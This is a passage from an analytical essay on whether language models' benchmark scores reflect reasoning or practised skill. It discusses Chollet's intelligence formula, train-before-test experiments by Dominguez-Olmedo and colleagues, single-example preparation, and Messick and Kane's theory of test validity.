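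The term "recall" can also be applied so broadly that no result would count against it. FrontierMath consists of new, unpublished mathematics problems written by experts. Fodor suspects that even a model that scores well on it may be using "complex but superficial heuristics" to guess the answers. He is right that a correct numerical answer doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it, but he doesn't explain how a heuristic that reliably solved hard new problems would differ from mathematical competence. Kambhampati's remark about fine-tuning has the same weakness, because he discounts in advance any improvement that comes from practice. This objection is separate from the charge that critics redefine novelty after each success, which concerns the problems rather than what the model has learned.

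In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. The model had no published solution to retrieve. Kambhampati accepts the achievement. He told Quanta Magazine that approximate retrieval is "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching, and that models stitch together steps like those in their training examples. If stitching can produce a proof that mathematicians had failed to find, then it includes much of what people ordinarily call reasoning.

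His best defence is that he and his colleagues made a specific prediction that was right about GPT-4, and published the results when o1 did much better. They can still make a narrower claim, that models don't reliably apply a general procedure as problems get longer. On 110 Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview's success rate fell to 23.6%.

Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* objects to this style of argument on the grounds that individual failures can't prove that reasoning is absent. People also make slips in long calculations. A rough calculation shows whether slips could account for o1-preview's results. Suppose that the model knows the right procedure but has the same chance p of a slip at every step. Its chance of completing n steps is then

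(1 − p)ⁿ

The short problems needed between 2 and 16 steps and the long ones between 20 and 40. Slips would explain the most of the drop if every short problem had 2 steps and every long one had 40. In that case, a success rate of 97.8% over 2 steps means that 1 − p is about 0.989, and 0.989⁴⁰ is about 0.64. o1-preview should still have solved about 64% of the long problems, far more than it did.

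A constant rate of slips therefore doesn't fully explain the failures, but the model may still have had a procedure. The longer problems had more blocks, and so more choices at each step. Valmeekam and colleagues also suspected that the early version of o1 they tested had a cap on the length of its reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that some widely cited failures of reasoning models came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Corrêa and colleagues report that newer models produced several valid plans of over 200 steps.

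The recall view would be wrong about planning if a model did as well on an unpractised kind of problem as on practised problems of equal difficulty, and kept doing so when the plans were longer than any in its training. To show this, researchers would need a model with published training data, so they could check that the data didn't contain the new kind of problem under any name. They would also need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model, such as how many possibilities a conventional planner has to search. Corrêa and colleagues come close, but the training data for their models was undisclosed, and their puzzle families had been public since at least 2023. If someone uses "recall" to mean a process inside the model, however widely it works, no test score could show whether the model is recalling, so they would have to say what other process could produce the same answers.

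## The view that skill is not intelligence

François Chollet grants that a heavily practised model has real skill, whatever happens inside it, but he asks how much information it took to acquire that skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited knowledge to build in, can "buy" any level of skill at any task. High skill is then good evidence of the developer's effort, but only weak evidence that the system could learn anything else.

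### Two ways to buy skill

Developers can write knowledge into a program by hand, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In the 1970s many researchers had expected that a program would need planning, learning and most other parts of rational thought to become a chess champion. But neither Deep Blue nor what its builders had learned was of much use beyond similar board games. Chollet argues that people use general abilities to learn chess, while a machine can win by shortcuts that involve none of them.

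Developers can also add training data. Chollet gives the example of a lookup table that treats each new input like the most similar one it has stored. The table hardly generalizes, and adding entries doesn't change that. But for a video game, a developer can generate as many situations as they like and store a good move for each. Eventually every new situation will be close to a stored one, and the table will play very well. Chollet thought that something similar had happened with OpenAI Five, a program for the game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of the public being able to play against it, people who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

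Unlike Block's machine, Chollet's table could do well on held-out items. A low expected error is therefore not enough for intelligence in his sense.

Chollet thinks people are right to take good chess as a sign of intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used a general ability to learn it. The inference fails for a machine that reached its skill in some other way. He gives the same answer to the complaint that people stop calling a task intelligent as soon as a machine can do it. Like Block, he credits the intelligence to the people who wrote a program, and he compares the finished program to the ink and paper of a written proof. More recently, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he has said that the focus on ever larger models made it harder to distinguish memorized skill from general intelligence.

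### The definition, term by term

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, relative to what the system already knew, how much experience it was then given, and how new the test was. In his sense, only the learning system can be intelligent, not the "skill program" it produces. If developers fine-tune a model on egg problems, the learning system is the original model together with the training method, and the skill program is the fine-tuned model.

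He measures information by algorithmic complexity. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that prints the string s, and H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that prints s when given t as input. If t contains most of s, H(s | t) is small. Programs are strings too, so the same measure can show how much of a solution is missing from t.

Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required score on the test. Let R be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training problems, and let L be the learning system before it trains on the task.

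The scope is the set of tasks on which we judge the system. Each task has a skill threshold θ that counts as solving it and a weight ω for how much we value solving it. Chollet insists on a scope because, under the "No Free Lunch" theorem, all methods do equally well when we average over every possible problem. No system can be intelligent at everything, so he recommends a scope of tasks that matter to people.

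Priors are the share of the solution that the system already has before training:

P = [H(S) − H(S | L)] / H(S)

This runs from 0 to 1. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so knowing French history doesn't raise a model's priors for egg problems.

Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. At each step t, it is the amount by which the new data could reduce what is missing from the solution, if the system made perfect use of them:

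E = (1 / H(S)) × Σₜ [H(S | Lₜ) − H(S | Lₜ, dataₜ)]

Here Lₜ is the system at step t. Once a system has learned a lesson, repeating it adds no experience. A slow learner that needs the same lesson a hundred times gains experience each time, so E can exceed 1.

Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when both R and L are available:

GD = H(S | R, L) / H(S)

(Chollet's verbal definition mistakenly reverses this, calling it the share "explained".) Suppose eggs break in every training problem, so R is the "multiply, then subtract" rule. If whole boxes fall in the test problems, R needs rewriting and the difficulty is high. If boxes also fell in training, R already covers them and the difficulty is close to zero.

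Chollet gives an example using labelled points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true, and one of the shortest rules that fit them is "true if above zero". The next point, −0.1, is true, so the short rule mislabels it. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearest one would label it correctly. Chollet concludes that the shortest summary of past data can leave out information a learner will need later.

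Putting the terms together gives:

I = average over tasks in the scope of { ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) }

The sum runs over the courses of training, C, that bring the system to the threshold, and Pr(C) is the probability of each. Unsuccessful courses add nothing, so a system that reaches the threshold only some of the time gets a lower value. The important part is the ratio, which divides the novelty of what the system learned to handle by all the relevant information it had.

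### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models are both certain to reach 90% on a test of word problems, one after heavy practice on similar problems and the other after very little.

| | Heavily practised model | Lightly practised model |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization difficulty (GD) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Priors (P) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience (E) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.3 = 2.0 |

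The rest of the formula is the same for both, so the lightly practised model comes out as twenty times more intelligent on this task.

Practice on similar problems affects both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. If it only increased E, the heavily practised model would get 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6. The result falls further, to 0.1, because the practised problems are so close to the test that their shortest solution needs hardly any changes to solve it. Moving the similar problems to pretraining would change little. They would count as priors instead of experience, but the difficulty would still fall because L would already contain much of the solution.

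For a system that could pass the test before any training, the formula gives a difficulty near zero, and so an intelligence near zero on that task, however good the system's answers are. This is because the formula measures learning, and such a system has nothing left to learn. The low value doesn't show that the system is a poor learner. The heavily practised model might have reached 90% with very little practice. Chollet says that skill gained through heavy practice "masks" a system's power to generalize, which is a more careful claim than saying that the power is absent. Similarly, Sutskever's student with 10,000 hours of practice may not have needed them all.

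### New to the developer as well

Chollet also ranks generalization by how far it reaches. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible game doesn't generalize, because it never faces uncertainty. Local generalization means handling new examples from a familiar distribution after dense practice, as when a program trained on many photographs of cats and dogs sorts new ones. Broad generalization covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the designers couldn't foresee. His example is a household robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered. Extreme generalization extends to new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 he thought only humans, and possibly some other species, were capable of it.

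On this scale, solving held-out egg problems after practising on thousands of similar ones is local generalization. The gains that Spiesberger and colleagues found on the unpractised halves of their benchmarks are also local generalization.

Chollet requires an intelligence test to use tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. He calls the ability to handle such tasks "developer-aware generalization". CoinRun, a video game for testing reinforcement learning, fails this requirement. Its test levels are new to the system, but developers have the program that generates them and can produce unlimited practice levels. Chollet would prefer to train a system on one game and then measure how much practice it needs to learn related games that its developers didn't know about. Psychologists likewise assume that people haven't practised for an intelligence test. A benchmark with a public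 training set, such as MATH, can't meet this standard, even if developers remove every test item from their data.

In the formula, a developer's knowledge affects a system's intelligence only if it has entered L or the training problems. Two identical models with identical training get the same value even if only one developer had seen the test. The requirement that the developer not know the tasks is a precaution for test designers, who usually can't check what went into a model.

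### Whether anyone can calculate it

The logician Yuri Gurevich doubts that the mathematics is sound. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), he points out that no program can calculate H for every string, or even come within a fixed margin of it.

The ratios also depend on the choice of programming language. Chollet correctly says that H is the same in every language up to a constant, but the constant can be enormous and doesn't cancel out when one H is divided by another. Suppose that in one language a task's difficulty ratio is 1/100, or 0.01, which counts as trivially easy. In a language that makes every program a million units longer, the ratio for the same task is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, which counts as nearly as hard as possible.

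Gurevich grants that people could in principle agree on a language with very little built into it. He also thinks the approach doesn't really depend on the formula, which can serve as inspiration. Chollet, similarly modest about applying the formula, says that measuring prior knowledge in full would be impractical. He recommends choosing systems with similar priors and comparing how much experience they need to reach the same skill.

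The informal argument about practice still holds, because it requires only that a test be less demanding for a learner who has practised on similar problems. But nobody can use the formula to tell which of two commercial models is more intelligent, particularly when their training data are secret.

### What evolution and schooling supply

People also start with useful assumptions about the world from evolution and get years of practice in school, so it might seem unfair to count a model's preparation against it.

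Chollet agrees that priors count for people as well as machines. He draws on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that humans have innate assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and space. He thinks a fair test should require these assumptions and nothing people learn later, so his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses wordless puzzles on coloured grids. He adds that evolution can't have supplied much more than this, because natural selection passes on information very slowly, and only about features of the environment that stay the same for a very long time. It could therefore have prepared people to recognize objects but not to solve word problems.

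He makes an exception for innate learning strategies, which he doesn't count against people because he thinks they "are" intelligence. Yet he admits in a footnote that the line between these strategies and ordinary knowledge is subjective, since knowledge also makes learning easier. The innate ability to navigate, for example, could be classed as either. A defender of language models can reply that if learning strategies count as intelligence when they come from evolution, they should also count when they come from pretraining.

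The formula partly answers this. P includes only information about the solution to the task. A general learning strategy contains little of that information, whatever its origin, while a pretraining corpus full of egg problems contains a lot. The difficult cases are in between, such as a habit of setting out word problems as equations.

### Pretraining as a shared cost

Developers pretrain a model once, and people then use it for thousands of different tasks, so it seems wrong to count all of the pretraining against each task. The formula avoids this by counting only relevant knowledge as priors. But it takes the ratio separately for each task and then averages, so knowledge that helps with a thousand tasks counts a thousand times. With invented values of 0.3 for difficulty, 0.5 for priors and 0.1 for experience, a model gets 0.5 on one task and averages 0.5 over a thousand, although it acquired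 the shared knowledge only once.

Chollet assumed for simplicity that a system begins each task with only its built-in priors and keeps nothing from earlier tasks. He said the scheme could easily be extended to lifelong learning, but didn't work out the extension. Researchers can also choose to start counting experience later. *PotARCin* (2026), which tests whether models can reuse the rules they infer in ARC puzzles, treats the few worked examples in a puzzle as the experience and the rule behind them as the skill, so on that reading pretraining isn't part of the experience.

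Chollet's more recent reply, written with Knoop and colleagues in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), is empirical. They argue that reasoning models are reliable only where their training covers the subject well and a program can check the answers, and that human reasoning isn't limited by knowledge in this way. If they are right, pretraining is more like learning a very large number of separate skills than getting a general education.

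They cite the main successes of 2025, in olympiad mathematics, contest programming and ARC, which all came in areas of this kind. That is suggestive, but developers also worked hardest on those areas, which would produce the same pattern. They also draw too sharp a contrast with people. Chase and Simon found that a chess master lost most of his advantage in remembering positions when the pieces were placed at random. Although this was a test of memory, it suggests that human experts also depend heavily on familiar material.

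### Whether practice can teach quick learning

A developer might train a model on so many kinds of task that it gets better at learning new kinds. This possibility would be hard for Chollet to deny, because his own laboratory, Ndea, is trying to build something similar. According to The Decoder, Ndea's system would discover reusable ideas as it solves problems and add them to a library, so it would need little training for new challenges.

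Under Chollet's definition, practice can also make a system more intelligent. The practised system is the L at the start of the next task. If it then learns a difficult and unforeseen task from a few examples, the ratio for that task is high. But Chollet can't accept a high score on the practised kind of task as evidence that the system has become more intelligent.

A model might instead do well because it has practised so much that almost nothing in the area is unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the report on the third version of Chollet's test, describes how developers could have a model invent and solve tasks like those on the test, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat. After training on millions of such tasks, the model may barely need to adapt to the real ones. The same training could also make the model a faster learner, so testers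 can tell the two explanations apart only by giving it kinds of tasks that the training didn't include.

### Whether efficient learning is intelligence

Chollet says that many definitions of intelligence may be valid and offers his as a useful target for research. Gurevich accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. Leslie Valiant, whose theory of learning supports the competence view, asked Gurevich what real phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. One could partly answer this for IQ tests, because their results predict success at school and elsewhere. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that he hadn't shown that ARC scores predict anything outside the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of general intelligence, raises the related worry that tests built on Chollet's definition may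 measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle.

Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, keep the distinction between skill and intelligence but want a broader definition of intelligence. They call an agent more intelligent the more efficiently it can achieve diverse goals in diverse worlds with little knowledge. They think that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, did well on ARC by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations. This works because a solver can check a guessed rule against the worked examples before answering, which most everyday problems don't allow. If so, intelligence requires the ability to handle a wide range of goals and worlds as well as efficient use of information.

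Someone who just wants egg problems solved may not care about the distinction between skill and intelligence. Chollet agrees that performance is the right measure when the exact task specified is the whole goal. Pfister and Jud put it more generally: skill and intelligence can replace each other as long as all the conditions are known in advance. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, from the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run his tests, calls automating most economically valuable work a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence". For a user who is satisfied with skill gained through training, the distinction therefore matters only when something unforeseen comes up.

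### Chollet's position in 2025 and 2026

In 2019 Chollet thought that deep-learning systems could do only local generalization and were much like his lookup table. He no longer says this of reasoning models. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that a system that passes the first version of ARC has "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and isn't relying purely on memorized skill. He added that passing shows rather little about how intelligent the system is. He remained unimpressed by pretraining, writing in the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that it had "plateaued on true generalization".

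This concession changed Chollet's view of how a test can mislead. He used to worry mainly about systems with almost no ability to generalize. He and his colleagues now argue that a model with a limited ability to adapt can score misleadingly well if it has trained on a lot of material similar to the hidden test items. They call this "knowledge overfitting" and believe it has happened with ARC, but they say they can't tell whether developers intended it or how much it raised the scores.

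*ARC-AGI-3* also replaces the old formula with a count. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and measures efficiency by the number of actions a system takes to complete an unfamiliar game. The count avoids Gurevich's objections, but it leaves out the priors, so hours of practice on similar games before the test don't add to it.

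When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best models scored below 1%. Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This counts as real progress by the standard Chollet set beforehand, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that current models have only skill gained from extensive training.

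In the toy table's terms, though, the result shows only that E was low from the first move onwards, not whether P was low or GD was high. Both depend on whether Astra had trained on games like those in the test. ARC Prize also reports that the model wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules in its own shorthand. That looks like learning during the game, but a model could have learned to write such rules from many similar games. Researchers could check by searching the training data for such games, or by testing the same model on a kind of game invented after its training ended.

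## The view that practice is fair when every model gets the same

Outsiders can rarely find out which problems a commercial model practised on. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume this won't change, because they think nobody can reliably detect, forbid or discourage training on the test task. Their remedy, train-before-test, therefore gives every model the same preparation, regardless of its earlier training. They object to calling a model better because it outscored one that had less practice, but they don't object to practice itself.

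### Altitude training

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude in their home countries were better prepared. People argued about the results, but the organizers let everyone train at natural altitude, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train.

The story is a better argument for tolerating practice than for equalizing it. The organizers permitted altitude training but didn't provide it, so a runner from a flat country still had to race against people who'd had more of it. To match the proposal for language models, they would have had to train all the runners at the same altitude for the same number of weeks. A race also differs from a benchmark because the gold medal goes to whoever runs fastest in Mexico City that day, while people usually take a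 benchmark score as a sign of something beyond the benchmark.

### Newer models against older ones

The main evidence comes from 56 base models, nearly all from 2022 to 2024. A base model has been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned to act as an assistant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because around then developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding instructions and answers to the pretraining data. Moving the cutoff by two months in either direction made little difference.

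They tested the models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. Models usually score higher if they are bigger or train on more text, so the comparison had to allow for computing power. They estimated each model's pretraining compute, C, as six times the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) times the number of training tokens. Then they fitted this equation to the scores:

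A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

A is the model's accuracy, and r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% with four options. Scores start to rise above guessing when log C reaches cₑ, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and ε is random noise. The important term is θ, the newer models' average lead over older models with the same compute.

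The newer models led the older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the same material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions, mostly multiple-choice, from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards the gap on each benchmark was about half a point and not statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the practice, and some jumped from the level of guessing. The MMLU result stayed the same when the newer models got a more favourable training setting.

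The researchers also tried to recreate the gap using only older models, comparing the originals with copies that had practised on the same material. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the real newer models had. After both groups received further practice, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark. This is good evidence that the method can remove an advantage that came from practice, because the researchers knew the advantage's source.

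Unequal practice had also distorted comparisons between developers. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models seemed clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 models and the Pythia models, an open family whose scores were no better than guessing. After the same preparation, all three families followed very similar trends. On MMLU, preparation moved models an average of 4.8 places in the ranking, and one model moved 16 places.

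Some abilities had also seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain scale. Older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining. After 64,000 practice examples, they began to do so at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, so much smaller models could do the task once they had practised it.

These comparisons are all at equal training compute, so newer models may still be better for users. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, while Llama 2 70B has 70 billion and trained on 2 trillion. The two used similar amounts of training compute and performed about equally well, which counts as little progress by this measure. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the smaller model is much cheaper to run.

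### Knowing the answer and choosing the letter

The clearest result comes from changing the question format. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia. In the multiple-choice format, the model is given four cities labelled A to D and must give the letter of the right one. In the completion format, it is given only the question, and the tester checks which of the four cities the model rates as the most likely continuation. Both formats require the same knowledge, but only multiple choice requires the model to match an answer to a letter.

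Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried both formats on MMLU and on two benchmarks that normally use completion: ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between newer and older models at equal compute.

| Benchmark | Completion | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal practice |
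|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models apparently scored higher than the older ones because they were better at answering multiple-choice questions, not because they knew more. Memorized test items are an unlikely explanation, because a similar gap appeared on two other benchmarks when the researchers changed the format. The practice questions for all three benchmarks came from the MMLU material, so the practice had to resemble the task but not the particular test.

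### What the mathematics result leaves open

The equal scores on GSM8K are harder to interpret, because no similar change of format separated mathematical skill from familiarity with the test. A model that trains on 600,000 mathematics problems may well learn some mathematics. If fine-tuning taught the older models what the newer ones had already learned in pretraining, the gap would have closed even though the newer models' earlier lead reflected real skill.

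Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models did better mainly because they had trained more on the test task. A defender of practised skill can accept this and reply that everyone gets good at word problems by practising. The experiment is strong evidence of what caused the lead, but it leaves open whether the newer models were really better at the problems.

Equal practice also worked less well on some harder benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the prepared models on five more benchmarks without changing the practice material. The gap almost disappeared on MuSR and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The people who chose these two for a public leaderboard thought they were unlikely to have leaked into training data, so preventing leaks evidently hadn't prevented unequal practice. But significant gaps remained on two others, falling only from 3.6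 to 2.4 points on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in MATH.

They suggest that the practice material didn't match these tests closely enough. For instance, MMLU Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When they removed six wrong options from every MMLU Pro question, the gap after practice fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. That supports their explanation, but anyone could explain any remaining gap this way after the fact. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to say in advance what counts as suitable practice.

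### Rankings that agree

If unequal practice distorts scores, it should also make benchmarks disagree about which models are best, since a model may have practised for one benchmark and not another. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt checked this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), using 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they ranked the released models, then fine-tuned every model on the benchmark's training set and ranked them again.

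They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. For each pair of models, one checks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before preparation and 12% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

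Zhang and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning had uncovered this order or produced it by making the models more alike. Before any preparation, they ranked the models by how well each predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was too recent to be in the training data. For base models, this ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after preparation, with an average τ of 0.78, so preparation probably did uncover an existing order. For models that developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, agreement was only 0.51, which makes this argument weaker for the kind of model most people use.

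Zhang and colleagues then looked for a single number per model that would account for the most variation across the whole table of scores. The best such number explained 70% of it before preparation and 86% afterwards. They think much of the remaining variation in ordinary scores may come from differences in practice rather than in underlying strengths.

Close agreement between all benchmarks can make it unclear what each one measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that if a mathematics benchmark correlates no better with other mathematics benchmarks than with a history quiz, it is hard to claim that it measures mathematics in particular. After preparation, the two mathematics benchmarks in the study by Zhang and colleagues passed this check, agreeing with each other at 0.84 and with other kinds of benchmark at 0.66 to 0.77. The language-understanding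 benchmarks failed it, agreeing with one another at 0.75 and with question-answering benchmarks at 0.76.

The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the single number tended to rise with pretraining compute. Much of the agreement may therefore reflect only that large models beat small ones. Choosing between models of similar size is harder, and the overall averages provide little evidence about whether equal preparation helps with that.

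### Preparation with a single answer

Fine-tuning on a large set of solved problems may teach the subject as well as the test format. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, developed a method that gives the model almost no outside material. The model first practises by reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it what kind of response the test requires. It then practises on the benchmark's own questions without being told the answers. It tries each question 32 times, and training treats its most common answer as correct.

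This seems to break the rule against training on test items, although the model sees only the questions and every model gets the same treatment. To check whether the models were merely adapting to those questions, Wang and Heckel prepared several models on half of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and found that accuracy was almost the same on the other half.

The first stage is necessary because a majority vote rewards any answer the model gives consistently, even if it is wrong. When Wang and Heckel skipped this stage for one small model on a medical benchmark, the model ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses.

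Wang and Heckel used the method to re-examine claims that further training had greatly improved models' reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, with versions of it that various researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel gave every model the same preparation, the lead almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions.

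The 27-point gap, however, comes from scores in earlier papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later scores themselves. This may matter, because a fine-tuned version of a small Llama model had a published score of 50.0% on MATH500 but scored only 46.3% after preparation, which should have helped it. The size of the original gap is therefore uncertain. But differences in testing can hardly explain the whole change, because the base version of the same Llama model rose from 0.6% to 40.5%.

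A model that goes from 0.6% to 40.5% after seeing one correct answer must already have had considerable mathematical ability that the ordinary test missed. But some of the improvement may be new skill, since the second stage gives the model a lot of practice at solving problems. It is therefore hard to call the whole gain "familiarity", as Wang and Heckel tend to do.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, was an exception. It kept a consistent lead over the base model after both had received the same preparation, so equal preparation doesn't erase every difference between models. Wang and Heckel suggest that learning from a strong teacher can produce lasting improvements in reasoning.

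On a clinical benchmark, the ordinary test made some models look much worse than they were. The models received a patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports, and had to name the illness. Google's Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9%, worse than random guessing, but 42.3% after preparation. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical version, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Two prepared Qwen3 models did about as well as doctors had in an earlier study. Wang and Heckel tested only the version of the benchmark that provides all the information at once, so the results don't show that these models could work out which tests to order.

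### What a score is evidence for

Specialists in educational testing had a framework for such cases long before language models. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity applies to the meaning people give to a score and the decisions they base on it, and "is not a property of the test or assessment as such".

*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) turns this into a procedure, in which the evidence testers need depends on exactly how they propose to interpret the scores. Suppose a model gets 60% on MMLU and a rival gets 53%. To predict that the first model will get about 60% of similar multiple-choice questions right, we only need to know that the test questions were a fair sample. To conclude that it knows more than its rival, we also have to assume that the two are equally good at picking letters. The results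 with the completion format show that this assumption is often false, but it is much more reasonable when both models have had the same practice. To conclude that the first model would be more helpful in an open conversation, we would need a different kind of evidence.

Messick describes two ways that something irrelevant to the ability being tested can affect scores. A test can be too easy for some people, as when a musician in a sight-reading test happens to get a piece they have practised. It can also be too hard for some, as when a science test contains so much difficult prose that poor readers can't show what they know. The Gemma models' results on the clinical benchmark look like an example of the second.

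If MMLU scores are supposed to measure knowledge, the main error behind the gap between older and newer models was probably that the older models' scores were too low. At equal compute, the older models had roughly the same knowledge as the newer ones, but the format kept them from showing it. This differs from the common description of unequal practice as inflating the scores of models that had more of it, much as teachers can inflate school results by coaching. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's approach to machine learning, warns that irrelevant factors are hard to detect because they can either help or hinder.

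Whether a skill is irrelevant depends on the purpose of the score. Messick says that difficult prose is a fair part of a science test if the test is meant to predict success in a job that also requires reading. Similarly, skill at choosing letters matters to someone who wants a model to sort documents into lettered categories, though it is irrelevant to a claim about knowledge.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom disputes this account of validity. He holds that a test is valid only if the ability it is supposed to measure exists and causes the scores. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) repeats his objection that Messick and Kane's concept is so broad that it is hard to say where anyone has established validity. The experiment with formats is useful on either account. The researchers changed the format without changing what the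 models knew, and the gap between newer and older models changed a great deal, so something other than knowledge was affecting the scores.

### What a model could become

Most users can't give a model extra training before they use it. Suppose one model scores 80% as released and 82% after extra training, while another goes from 60% to 85%. A company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own work should probably start with the second, but someone who just wants to ask questions should choose the first.

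Zhang and colleagues made this distinction more explicit when they revised their paper. In the first version (2025), they present equal preparation as a possible solution to contradictory rankings. In the 2026 version, they say that it measures "model potential", meaning what a model can achieve after adaptation, and that testing models as released remains useful for judging whether they are ready to use. This claim is more modest, and the evidence supports it better. They add that developers often adapt models before deploying them, and that no benchmark exactly matches a real application.

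A model's measured "potential" also depends on the practice material. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. That is larger than many of the differences between models that people want to measure. Results from their own method, which uses a single example, varied by less than one point when they changed the example. But the method relies on a majority vote, which doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, where two correct programs may look very different.

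Giving every model the same practice also doesn't equalize their total practice, because some models have had more beforehand. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that their argument holds only if practice reaches a point where more of it no longer helps, so that earlier differences stop mattering. The older models caught up, which is some evidence that this happened on MMLU and GSM8K. But if every model practises to that point, the final scores can't show which model learned fastest, and that is what Chollet would want to know.

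Preparing every model before testing also takes a lot of computing time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours on high-end processors to fine-tune their models, and about 400 to test them. When Wang and Heckel compared methods for one small model on GSM8K, ordinary fine-tuning followed by testing took about 32 times as long as testing alone, and their own method took 6.6 times as long. Zhang and colleagues reply that if rankings agree after preparation, people will need fewer benchmarks. They also note that many recent benchmarks have no training set, and ask benchmark makers to start providing training sets again.

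The method is least useful for the models that matter most to the public. Outsiders can fine-tune a model only if the developer publishes it or offers fine-tuning as a service, and some commercial developers don't make this easy. Zhang and colleagues say that in this case "the problem is with the model provider", which may be fair but doesn't help anyone compare those models. These three studies tested no leading commercial systems and no model with more than 70 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the results apply to today's strongest models.

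Developers could at least publish what their models trained on. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should report how much of the test data was in the training data, and found that they had done so for only 9 of 30 models. But such reports would cover only the test data itself, so a developer could truthfully report no overlap with GSM8K after training a model on a million egg problems with different numbers.

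## What exam preparation does for human test-takers

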